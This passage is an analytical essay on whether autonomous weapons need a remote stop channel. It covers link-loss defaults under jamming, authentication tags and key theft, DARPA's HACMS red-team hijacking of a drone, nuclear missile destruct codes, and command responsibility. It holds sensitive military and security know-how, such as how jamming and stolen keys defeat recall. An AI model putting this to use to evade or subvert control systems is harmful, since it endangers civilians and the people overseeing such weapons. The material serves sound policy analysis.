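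Restricting the targets works best for objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because their military character doesn't depend on the situation. A bridge is a lawful target only while its military use or importance makes it one, and it may lose that status once the enemy's column has crossed. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most modern conflicts. They argue that such limits can support a person's judgement about a particular situation but cannot replace it.

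If no civilians are present and none can arrive, the commander can reasonably rely on the assumptions he made at launch, and the weapon may need much less supervision. Air-defence crews try to create such conditions by warning civilian aircraft and ships to stay out of the area while the weapon is active. Where civilians are close by and circumstances change quickly, Boulanin and colleagues think that planning assumptions are not enough and that the attacker must also supervise the weapon and tightly limit where and for how long it operates. They conclude that the law seems to require human supervision "in all but the most static and predictable" environments.

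On this reasoning, a weapon that nobody can recall is acceptable only in a few cases. Better planning also does not answer one ethical objection. A commander who describes a kind of target in advance has not decided to kill any particular person, and gives up the chance to spare someone the law would allow them to attack. This objection is strongest for weapons that target people and has little force for one that shoots down missiles.

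### Mines and torpedoes that become harmless

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 in effect prescribes a link-loss default for mines and torpedoes, which had no radio link and could not be recalled. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss.

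The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines accepts that a navy may release a weapon it cannot call back, but limits how long or in what circumstances that weapon stays dangerous. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid it. No similar rule applies to loitering munitions, but if one did, a Harpy without a receiver would have to disarm itself after one of its nine hours. The convention sets no fixed deadline for an anchored mine that stays in place.

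The rules for landmines are more detailed. They are set out in Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves, and no more than one in ten may fail to do so within 30 days. They also need a backup, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The same rules apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless the army lays them in a marked, fenced and guarded area.

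The protocol thus lets an army control the area around a weapon instead of limiting the weapon itself. Boulanin and colleagues, who regard landmines as a crude kind of autonomous weapon, say that warning signs and fences were ineffective at reducing the danger to civilians. For the states that join it, the 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct.

Both precedents support the idea that an expiry time can make a weapon without recall more acceptable, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the weapon safe. A timer limits how many people may come across a live mine, but until the timer runs out, the mine will kill a farmer as readily as a soldier. The time limit also has to be short compared with how long it is likely to be before someone arrives, and 30 days is too long for a path that villagers use every morning.

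### How long a decision stays good

A simple model shows how much the length of the mission matters. Suppose that changes which would alter the decision to attack, such as a family coming home, happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that none has happened after t hours is:

P(unchanged) = exp(−λt)

If λ is 0.1, there is one such change every ten hours on average. A commander who approves an attack can be about 95 per cent sure that the scene will be the same half an hour later, but only 55 per cent sure after six hours. The table also includes an emptier place and a busier one. All the rates are invented. The shortest time is the HARM missile's, and the longest is the manufacturer's figure for the Harpy.

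| Place and rate of change | 4.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sea, 0.01 an hour | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94% | 91% |
| Farmland, 0.1 an hour | 99% | 95% | 55% | 41% |
| Busy town, 1 an hour | 93% | 61% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

In this model, risk depends only on the rate multiplied by the time, so nine hours over the empty sea are no riskier than 54 minutes over the farmland. A rule that limited only flying time would be too strict at sea and too lenient in a town. The Pentagon's directive sensibly calls for limits on both time and area.

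Information about a target starts to age when someone last looks at it, which may be well before launch. If the reconnaissance picture of the farmland is three hours old when the drone takes off, the chance that it is still accurate has already fallen to 74 per cent. Real changes are also less evenly spread over time than the model assumes. People go to work at dawn, and they run from explosions, so the first strike may make the scene much less predictable for the next munition.

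A defender of advance directives could argue that the weapon should check the target area again before it attacks. The directive might include an instruction to abort if the sensors detect anyone on foot near the target. If the drone could detect 80 per cent of the relevant changes, the rate of undetected changes over the farmland would fall to 0.02 an hour. The chance of missing at least one change in six hours would be about 11 per cent, compared with 45 per cent without the check. This is a large improvement, and any weapon that flies without a receiver ought to have such a check if its sensors allow it.

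The 80 per cent figure is doubtful because, as Danks observes, AI can be very reliable in a particular context without being good at recognising that the context has changed. A drone might reliably spot a person on foot because someone included that case in its directive, but fail to recognise a white sheet hanging from a tank's turret as a sign of surrender. It also has no way to tell that a ceasefire has been declared.

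The case for settling control before launch is therefore strong for a short mission against a clearly military target in an empty area. It weakens as the flight gets longer and as more civilians are likely to come near, and it is poor for a nine-hour search over inhabited land.

### The tired supervisor

The best reply to this conclusion is that it compares advance planning with an ideal operator, while real operators monitor long missions poorly. Boulanin and colleagues report that people pay less attention to a machine the more reliable they think it is, and that an operator who has not been following events struggles to catch up in an emergency. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the officer in charge described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The operator may be least useful on the longest missions, where the commander's original decision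 is most likely to be out of date. A team that spent a week planning the mission might well make better decisions than one bored operator during it.

This is a good argument for planning carefully, and it reduces the value of recall. But an army can write a thorough directive and still keep a receiver on the weapon. Many of the best reasons to recall a weapon do not depend on anyone watching its video. Headquarters may learn of a ceasefire, or a patrol may report that villagers are returning, and someone then only has to send the order.

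The machine can also alert an operator when it needs human oversight. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian ocean surveillance vessel that switches from autonomous to remote operation when it needs oversight, for example to avoid a collision, so operators don't have to watch it constantly. An armed drone could similarly alert its operator when it finds a possible target, and turn back if it gets no answer.

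The reply is more persuasive where the enemy's jamming would block the call as well as the recall order. A drone that turned back whenever it got no answer would then be useless, so the army has to choose between a weapon that acts on old instructions and no attack at all. It may still be able to make those instructions more recent. Instead of sending one munition to search for six hours, it could send twelve in succession for half an hour each, and decide before each launch whether to go ahead. Over the farmland in the table, each decision would have a 95 per cent chance of remaining good until the end of the search, provided that someone had just looked at the area. The army would need more munitions, a launch site close enough for short flights, and some other way of seeing the target, because without new information each decision would merely repeat the last.

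## Can a weapon obey its operator's stop order and refuse the enemy's?

Even if the drone's flight lasts only half an hour, a family may walk into the farmyard after the commander has approved the launch. To stop the attack, the operator needs a receiver on the drone, but Danks objects that the enemy will try to use it too. Modern cryptography makes it practically impossible to forge an order by guessing, but it doesn't help if the enemy steals the key, finds a flaw in the drone's software or blocks the signal.

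### How a weapon checks an order

In the simplest scheme, the control station and the drone hold the same secret key, a long random number. When the operator sends an order, the station uses the order and the key to calculate a tag, a string of bits that it sends with the order. The drone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and obeys only if the tags match. An enemy who intercepts the transmission learns one order and its tag, but can't work out the tag for any other order without the key.

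The enemy could still record a genuine order to turn back and replay it on a later mission. To prevent this, the station numbers its orders and includes the number in the calculation. The drone then ignores any order whose number is no higher than that of the last order it accepted.

A tag of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the enemy makes k guesses, and k is small compared with 2ⁿ, his chance of success is about:

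P ≈ k × 2⁻ⁿ

An enemy who guesses authentication tags at 1,000 a second makes 3.6 million guesses in an hour. If the tag is 64 bits long, his chance of forging a stop order in that time is about 2 in 10¹³. With a 32-bit tag it would be about 1 in 1,200, which is uncomfortably high for a large fleet, and sending the extra 32 bits takes almost no bandwidth.

An enemy who wants to forge orders will therefore look for the key. If every drone in the fleet shares one key, he may recover it from a single drone that crashes largely intact behind his lines. An army can limit the damage by giving each drone its own key. It can also use digital signatures, in which the station signs orders with a private key and the drone carries only the matching public key. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so an enemy who takes the drone apart can't forge orders with what he finds.

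The private key remains in the control station, which may be a laptop a few kilometres from the front. An insider could use or sell the key. The army could require signatures from two people, but that would also slow genuine orders, and the crew in Serbia had three seconds left when they steered their missile away from the church.

A valid authentication tag proves that someone with the key sent the order, but the order may still be unwise, or someone may have tricked the operator into believing the tank was an ambulance.

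### What the HACMS programme proved

The check can also fail if the software that performs it is flawed. A malformed message may corrupt a badly written program before it has checked the tag. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several years in the 2010s trying to build vehicle software without such flaws, in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the results in *The HACMS program*. They helped to lead the programme, so this is an insider's account, though the programme had professional hackers test its vehicles.

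These hackers, known as the Red Team, began with the unimproved vehicles, including an ordinary quadcopter. After six weeks with the documentation and source code, they could make the quadcopter ignore its operator in flight and fly it themselves. An abort button would have been useless to the operator during such an attack. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer had cared more about making sure someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

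The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software using formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires. They proved that the new software was memory-safe, which rules out a large family of attacks that work by corrupting memory. They also proved that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any authenticated, well-formed message that reached it would eventually take effect. These proofs come fairly close to describing a system that Danks doubts anyone can build, one that obeys its owner and can't be tricked by an enemy.

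The Red Team had another six weeks with the rebuilt quadcopter, again with the source code, and could not break in by radio. In the next phase, the researchers made the test harder by adding an unverified camera application and giving the Red Team full control of the part of the computer that ran it. Verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, separated this part from the rest. The Red Team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but did not affect the flight.

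The researchers also worked on the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. It passed the same kind of security test, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In the last phase they added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In a demonstration, the helicopter stayed in its zone both when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software and when a camera arrived with such software already installed. A geofence like this would make hijacking much less dangerous. An enemy who gained control of an armed drone could still attack anything inside the zone, but could not fly it home to attack its own brigade.

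HACMS does not address several of the threats. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. They focused on remote attacks, the main worry for fleets, because an attacker can repeat them against many vehicles at once. But enemies do recover crashed drones, and a corrupt supplier can tamper with a chip.

A proof also depends on its assumptions. Other researchers tested many compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a computer, and found errors even in CompCert, a compiler that had been proved correct. The errors were in parts that the proof did not cover or assumed to be correct. The parts it covered did remarkably well in the tests. Similarly, the proof about genuine orders on the quadcopter shows only that they take effect "eventually", so it would still hold if a stop order took effect after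 the explosion.

Six weeks is short compared with the years a hostile government might spend, and attackers' tools have improved since then. Unlike a test result, a proof isn't weakened by better tools as long as its assumptions are true.

However, proving software correct takes a lot of work. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code, which took its team two person-years to design and write and eleven more to prove correct. Proving all the software on a drone that recognises tanks would be too much work for anyone. A receiver that accepts only a stop order would need much less code than one that also accepts new routes and targets, so it would be a good candidate for proof.

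According to DARPA, parts of the US government and the defence industry have since adopted the tools. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* reports that Congress told the Pentagon to study them. This is far from showing that any armed drone in service has a proven command link.

### Silence has no tag

The HACMS proofs apply only to messages that reach the drone, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that jamming can block them. Better cryptography would not help, because the drone checks a message by its tag and has nothing to check when no message arrives. The enemy may be jamming, a hill may be in the way, the radio may have failed, or the operator may have nothing to send. If the station sent a signed signal every few seconds, the drone could detect that it had lost contact, but it still couldn't determine why.

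A jammer can therefore always make the drone do whatever its designer programmed it to do when the link is lost. The table compares the main link-loss defaults, using deductions from what each default does rather than trial results.

| When contact is lost, the weapon will | What this gives a jammer | What this leaves the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | No protection, though he can block a stop order | No way to stop the weapon while the jamming lasts |
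| Loiter | Time to move away or shoot the weapon down | A decision to make if contact returns before the fuel runs out |
| Return to base | A way to turn back every weapon he can jam | The weapon, for another mission, if its navigation still works |
| Destroy itself | A way to destroy every weapon he can jam | Near-certainty that the weapon won't attack, but no weapon |
| Continue until a timer runs out, unless the operator renews it | Protection only if the weapon hasn't attacked by the time the timer runs out | A way to stop the weapon by not renewing it, after a delay |

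Returning and self-destructing are the safest defaults for civilians on the ground. But the enemy can trigger either one by jamming the drone, so an army under heavy jamming would soon switch them off. Loitering only delays the problem, because the drone still needs another default for when its fuel runs low.

If a drone continues its attack when it receives no signal, the enemy has little reason to block its stop orders, though this design seems the worst choice for anyone who values recall. If the drone is attacking a tank and its radio channel carries only stop orders, jamming that channel could only keep the operator from sparing the enemy's own crew. An enemy who understood the design would leave the channel alone. In practice he may not know which drones have such a channel, and he will often be jamming the same frequencies to stop other drones, so some stop orders will still fail to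 arrive. He has no reason to target them specifically unless he wants the attack to go ahead, for instance because pictures of dead civilians would help his cause.

With a renewal timer, the operator stops the weapon by sending nothing, so a jammer has no stop order to block. Suppose a ceasefire begins while a munition with a twenty-minute timer is searching for radars. Headquarters stops sending renewals, and within twenty minutes the munition disarms itself or flies home, even if the enemy is jamming every frequency. The munition needs its own clock, since an enemy may be able to falsify the time signal from navigation satellites. The renewals also need tags and numbers, or someone who wanted the war to continue could replay an old one.

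The drawback is that the enemy can end a long mission by jamming for longer than the timer runs, though he has to block every renewal in that time. If the station sends a renewal every minute and each has a one in ten chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of twenty arrives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This assumes that each minute is independent. Real jamming tends to persist once it starts, so the true figure would probably be lower.

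A longer timer lets more missions continue, but the robot takes longer to stop after the operator quits renewing it. The armed robot that mistook delivery vans for enemy vehicles attacked one every ten minutes. A twenty-minute timer would allow at most two more attacks after the last renewal, compared with 36 in six hours without any way to stop it. The timer would not help a family who arrived thirty seconds before impact. An army that wants to protect such people too needs a direct stop order, with the timer as a backup for when that order can't get through.

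### A destruct command for nuclear missiles

American officials argued over a stop-only channel for decades before anyone proposed one for drones. When the armed forces test a long-range missile, a safety officer can usually blow it up by radio if it goes off course, but missiles with nuclear warheads have never carried a self-destruct device. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace the decision to leave it out to the Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles. Relying on Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, they report that the command feared the Soviet Union would find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, thought people with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct mechanism to turn the weapons into duds.

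In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident, it would immediately make every effort to destroy the weapon or make it harmless. Neither could do this once a missile was in the air. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised the issue in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988) and then designed a system for such control. He searched military and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea.

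*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes the design. Satellites, radars or sensors near the silos would report every launch to a control centre. The people with authority to order a nuclear attack would then determine whether they had ordered the launch. If they had not, the centre would send a destruct code through satellites, and the missile or its warhead would blow up in space, about halfway along its path. Frankel calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts on a distant satellite would be powerful enough.

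Frankel thought that quietly disarming the warhead, though cheaper, would not be enough, because the country under threat would see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed. That country would have to be told where to look, and then see the missile destroyed. A cruise missile could instead turn towards the open ocean and climb to where radar could follow it.

The destruct code would be a random number stored both in the missile and at the control centre. It would not need a tag, because there is only one possible order and nobody can replay a code against a missile it has already destroyed. Frankel proposed that the missile accept only a limited number of attempts. With the 32-bit code he used as an example and a limit of 100 attempts, the enemy's chance of guessing right would be about 1 in 43 million.

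The armed forces worried more that an adversary would steal the destruct command than guess it. In February 1990 the Air Force and the Navy still objected that destruct devices would let an adversary neutralise an American strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990). Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, summed up their position as "the adversary might find out how to do it and you lose". He replied that a country trying to build a shield against missiles could surely build a secure link to its own. This reply is weak because the shield did not exist either. The physicist Peter Zimmerman welcomed Nunn's call for a review but was unsure whether anyone could build a destruct device without compromising the missiles' security.

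Frankel proposed keeping the codes for different missiles at separate sites, so that a spy at one missile field could betray only a small part of the arsenal. He also proposed splitting each code into pieces held at several centres, so that no single centre could send it. If, say, any three of five pieces were enough, the system would still work after an attack destroyed two of the centres.

Frankel conceded that none of this eliminates the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". So Frankel added a disable code. After making an irreversible decision to attack, the leadership could send this code to switch off the destruct mechanism. Nobody could then switch it back on remotely, so stolen destruct codes would be useless.

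With the disable code, the missile has a stop-only channel during peace and crisis but can no longer be overridden remotely once nuclear war begins. This is a clever answer to the military's objection, because the accidents Frankel feared would mostly happen when no war was under way. However, the disable code must also be kept secret, since someone planning an unauthorised launch would want it. Frankel suggested that senior commanders hold these codes even when junior ones had authority to launch.

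The answer is less convincing for a launch on warning, in which a country fires its missiles because its sensors report an attack that has not yet landed. Frankel wanted the destruct mechanism left on in this case because it would give leaders about twenty more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. But if the warning was true, an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the missiles during those minutes, which is what the Air Force feared. A president who believed he could reverse a launch might also be more willing to order one. Frankel mentions this danger but thinks the history of the Cold War makes it unlikely.

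The retired submarine commanders Frankel consulted were "implacably opposed" to electronic locks that would prevent them from launching without a code from higher command. They were also uneasy about destruct devices, mainly because these would make the missiles more complicated and less reliable. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct device because it would still let them control the launch.

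Nunn got a review in 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), which he later co-chaired. A committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, examined the safeguards on American nuclear weapons, and one of its five study groups dealt with "Remote Destruct Options". The missiles did not change, and in a speech of March 2001, *Moving Away from Doomsday*, Nunn said that neither the United States nor Russia could divert or destroy its missiles after launch. He told Aviation Week, in *CHEAP MISSILE DEFENSE*, that destruct devices would be the shortest and cheapest route to missile defence. In 2003 a briefing by RAND, the American research institute, set out a plan that began with consultations on such a system and ended with its deployment. NTI later urged President Biden's team to look at the idea again.

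Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the proposal in 2024. They want a one-way link, so that the missile can receive signals but not transmit them, with codes loaded immediately before launch. They think officials have badly underestimated how well modern technology can protect such a link. Cryptography has improved since 1990, but guessing the codes was never the serious danger. The scheme is secure only if nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, and General Power was worried about insiders who could do that.

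The Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association. Its missiles have no comparable safeguard after launch.

The military won this argument without a public test of whether the codes could be kept safe, so the outcome is weak evidence about what is technically possible. It is also a poor guide to drones, because losing a drone to a stolen code matters far less than losing an entire nuclear force in flight, which could mean losing a war.

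### What each kind of channel is worth

Suppose an operator needs to stop a drone in 2 per cent of missions. The order arrives half the time, and when it does, it prevents a loss of 100, on a scale where a wasted drone is a loss of 10. The power to stop then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 per mission. Suppose also that the enemy triggers a false stop in 1 per cent of missions, wasting the drone each time. The average loss from false stops is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 per mission.

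If the channel can also redirect the drone, the enemy has a 0.1 per cent chance of hijacking the drone and sending it against, for example, the brigade's own headquarters. A hijacking would cause a loss of 1,000, so the risk adds an average loss of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.

| Design | Gain from real stops | Loss from false stops | Loss from hijacking | Average per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No receiver | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
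| Stop-only channel | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Full control | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

With these figures, a stop-only channel leaves the army better off than having no receiver, and full control leaves it slightly worse off. This is because a hijacked drone can do a hundred times as much damage as a forged stop. The stop-only channel would remain worthwhile until the enemy triggered false stops ten times as often as assumed.

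All the figures are invented, and some changes to them would erase or reverse the result. If jamming let through only one stop order in twenty, the stop-only channel would break even. If the weapon were an interceptor and a false stop let a missile hit a city, the harm might be 500 instead of 10. The channel would then do five times as much harm as good, provided that the enemy could still trigger a false stop in one in a hundred missions.

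The table also undervalues full control because it leaves out the benefit of redirecting. An operator who can send the drone after a different tank saves a mission that a stop would waste. If redirecting added more than 0.1 per mission, full control would beat having no receiver, and if it added more than 1, full control would also beat the stop-only channel. Verified software could change the answer too. If it cut the chance of a hijack to a tenth, full control would be worth 0.8 before counting any benefit from redirecting.

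The zero for hijacking in the stop-only row is correct only if an intruder can't get from the stop receiver to the navigation software. If the two share a computer, an intruder might do this and turn the stop-only channel into a full control channel. A designer can prevent this by wiring the receiver only to the arming circuit, or by using the kind of separation that held up in the HACMS tests.

The comparison so far treats each mission separately, but a flaw shared by a fleet can cause many losses at once without changing the average. If 1,000 drones with full control share a flaw that the enemy has a one in a thousand chance of finding, the average loss from hijacking is still 1 per drone, but if the enemy finds the flaw, the total loss is 1,000,000.

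A shared flaw in the stop-only channel is less frightening. If there were a 1 per cent chance that the enemy could stop all 1,000 drones at once, the army would risk a loss of 10,000, but the average loss would still be 0.1 per drone. Separate keys would make this less likely but wouldn't help against an error in software that every drone runs.

Losing every drone on the same day may be worse than losing the same number over a year, because the enemy can attack while the army has none. With these figures, the power to stop gains the army 1,000 over the 1,000 missions, so it is worth having unless losing the whole fleet at once would cost more than 100,000, ten times what the drones would cost if the army lost them one by one. That seems unlikely for an army that also has artillery and aircraft, but it is quite plausible for a country whose survival depends on the threat of nuclear retaliation.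 This is the best argument for the Strategic Air Command's choice.

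## Who answers for a weapon that nobody could stop

An army that uses weapons it cannot stop accepts that some will hit the wrong targets and that the people who launched them will be unable to intervene. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004 for machines whose behaviour their makers can neither foresee nor control. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007.

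### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without identifying who is responsible. He allows for accidents, so the premise rules out only weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

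Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine acted for a reason, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, and he considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine should face it in this case.

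The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer accepts a risk when he sends the weapon into action, and he answers for the result as an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow thinks this comparison may hold while the machine is merely unpredictable. Once it really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it, and he would be blamed for a decision he did not make.

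People could blame the machine only if they could punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person. Sending it to die would then be as bad as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

Sparrow concludes that, for the foreseeable future, robot weapons will be like child soldiers in having too much autonomy for the people who send them to control them, but too little to be held responsible themselves. An army could still blame the commander, though this would be unfair to him. It would also be unfair to the dead if nobody were held responsible.

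Recall matters very little to this argument. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble other long-range weapons that may go astray, so a Harpy without a receiver would probably not create the gap in responsibility he describes. An aircraft with a working radio might, if it chose its targets faster than its operator could follow. But Sparrow also objects to anti-personnel mines, because nobody who uses them takes responsibility for deciding who dies. A Harpy crew is rather like people laying mines in this respect, since it decides only that some radar should be destroyed.

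The step from unpredictability to real choice is the weakest part of the argument, and Sparrow admits that the difference remains "somewhat mysterious". *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that arguments like his rest on an incoherent assumption. One could press the objection by saying that a machine ought to answer for what it does if it truly decides, and that otherwise the decisions belong to the people who built and used it. Child soldiers are a fair reply, since they make decisions without being fully responsible for them. But the law can still hold the adults who send them responsible. In 2012 the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat, without needing proof that he controlled each shot they fired. A commander could similarly answer for deploying a machine he should not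 have deployed.

### Command responsibility without a subordinate

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the legal version of the argument. A crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. A robot can kill a civilian, but it has no mind and so cannot be guilty, and its operator may not have intended or foreseen the killing. *Mind the Gap* concludes that an operator would be directly guilty only if he deployed the weapon to commit a crime.

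Prosecutors might instead turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by the people under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, sets out the rule for military commanders. In the wording given by Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, it has roughly four elements:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
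- he knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to
- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress it, or to report it for investigation
- the crime resulted from his failure to control those forces properly

Human Rights Watch argues that the first element can never be met, because a machine that cannot commit a crime cannot be a criminal subordinate. This seems right, but the crew who launch the machine are subordinates, and a court does not need the machine to be one too. If the crew deliberately send a munition into a crowded market, their commander can be liable under Article 28, just as if they had used a mortar. Human Rights Watch replies that treating the robot as a weapon changes little, since its user may still not have foreseen the harm. But that problem concerns the user's knowledge, and it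 arises whether the robot counts as a soldier or a weapon.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish a crime. Human Rights Watch reads this to mean that a commander is not liable for what a weapon does while he lacks that ability, for example because communications have failed. If the weapon is designed without remote override, he lacks it for the whole flight. The result would be perverse, because an officer could go to prison for failing to use his drone's radio, but not if the drone had no radio.

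A court could avoid this by treating the launch itself, when the commander still had complete control, as his failure. The fourth element, causation, may help. Lawyers have disagreed about whether a superior's failure must have caused the crime, but Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* takes the ICC's wording to require it. Launching a weapon that nobody can stop is plainly a cause of what follows. But a person must still have committed an underlying crime, and no international court is known to have tried such a case.

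A commander's knowledge is harder to prove. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. Appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior must have information that puts him on notice of offences, and that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Under that tribunal's rules, knowing what a weapon could do would not be enough. The ICC's "should have known" standard is broader, but a commander whose munition sends back no pictures has nothing to notice until after the explosion.

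Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about others with the same programming. It probably should, because munitions running the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. If one munition mistakes a weather radar for a military radar, that is much stronger evidence about the others than one soldier's crime is about the rest of his platoon.

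Nobody can usefully punish a robot, but after the first wrong strike a commander can ground the remaining munitions and report the fault. He has been warned, and he still controls the next launch. If he launches another anyway, a prosecutor has a much stronger case over the second strike than over the first.

### The officer who approved the launch

Some people think that removing the power to intervene makes responsibility clearer. When an operator can stop an attack, the officer who approved it can say he relied on the operator, and the operator can say he relied on the software and had ten seconds to decide. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame for a complex system he had very little control over. A weapon without a receiver has no operator to take the blame in this way. The officer who approves its launch knows that nobody will correct his mistakes,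 so he has a strong reason to look for them first. An advance control directive would also put his signature on the decision.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. His consent would remove some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow, but it would not give him a guilty mind. A general who had promised to answer for everything could fairly lose his job over an attack he didn't foresee, but he should not go to prison for it.

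The comparison with artillery works best when the commander can estimate the risk. Suppose tests show that a type of munition attacks the wrong target on one flight in 200, and a commander launches 100 of these munitions. The chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. He cannot tell which flight will go wrong or whom it will kill. An artillery officer likewise knows how widely his shells scatter but not where the next one will land. Both can answer for whether the risk was worth taking, even though neither could predict the particular error.

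If the true rate turns out to be one in ten because the testers were careless, the commander has a reasonable defence and the testers must answer for the error. A gap in responsibility remains only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have tested for. This gap is much narrower than the one Sparrow describes, although it may widen for weapons that keep learning after the tests.

A person can be answerable for a bad gamble without being guilty of a crime. Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians, and a 1-in-200 chance of error falls far short of such knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal was somewhat stricter with commanders, holding in its 2003 conviction of Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who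 fired badly tested munitions into a city might be guilty.

### Designers who left out the stop

The officer who approves a launch has probably not chosen the weapon's design. Engineers and officials decided years earlier that it would have no receiver, and they may have given him no other weapon. In that case, he could refuse to launch, but he could not launch a weapon that he could later recall.

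The engineers have several defences. They disclosed the missing receiver, so on Sparrow's reasoning the army took on the risk. Human Rights Watch reports that American military contractors are immune from lawsuits if they followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the armed forces. They are also immune from civil claims over wartime acts. Even without these protections, a victim would struggle to prove a manufacturing defect in a weapon that worked as intended. A criminal case would be harder still, because under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime is generally liable only if their purpose was to facilitate it.

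The officials who ordered the design are not much easier to hold accountable. American law protects the military from suits over policy decisions, and Human Rights Watch thinks these would probably include the choice of weapons. Article 28 also sets a stricter test of liability for civilian superiors than for officers. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a civilian must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A minister who approved a closed design five years before the war could hardly have had such information.

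A closed design concentrates the blame on one officer, but he is only partly responsible. The people who took away his ability to correct a mistake may have made the more important decision.

Outsiders may not even learn who the officer was. Malik and colleagues point out that when a person authorises an attack long before the machine carries it out, the written authorisation becomes essential evidence. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Strong technical evidence points to an American and Israeli origin, but no public record shows who authorised its release. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, and that the committee be able to question the people who reviewed it. Of the six committees they examined, at most one could lawfully receive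 this notice today.

The proposal covers offensive cyber weapons, but it would also suit a munition without a receiver, since a person makes every important decision about it in advance. The record would have to start before the launch order, however, or it would identify the colonel and leave out whoever rejected a stop-only channel.

### Tracking and tracing

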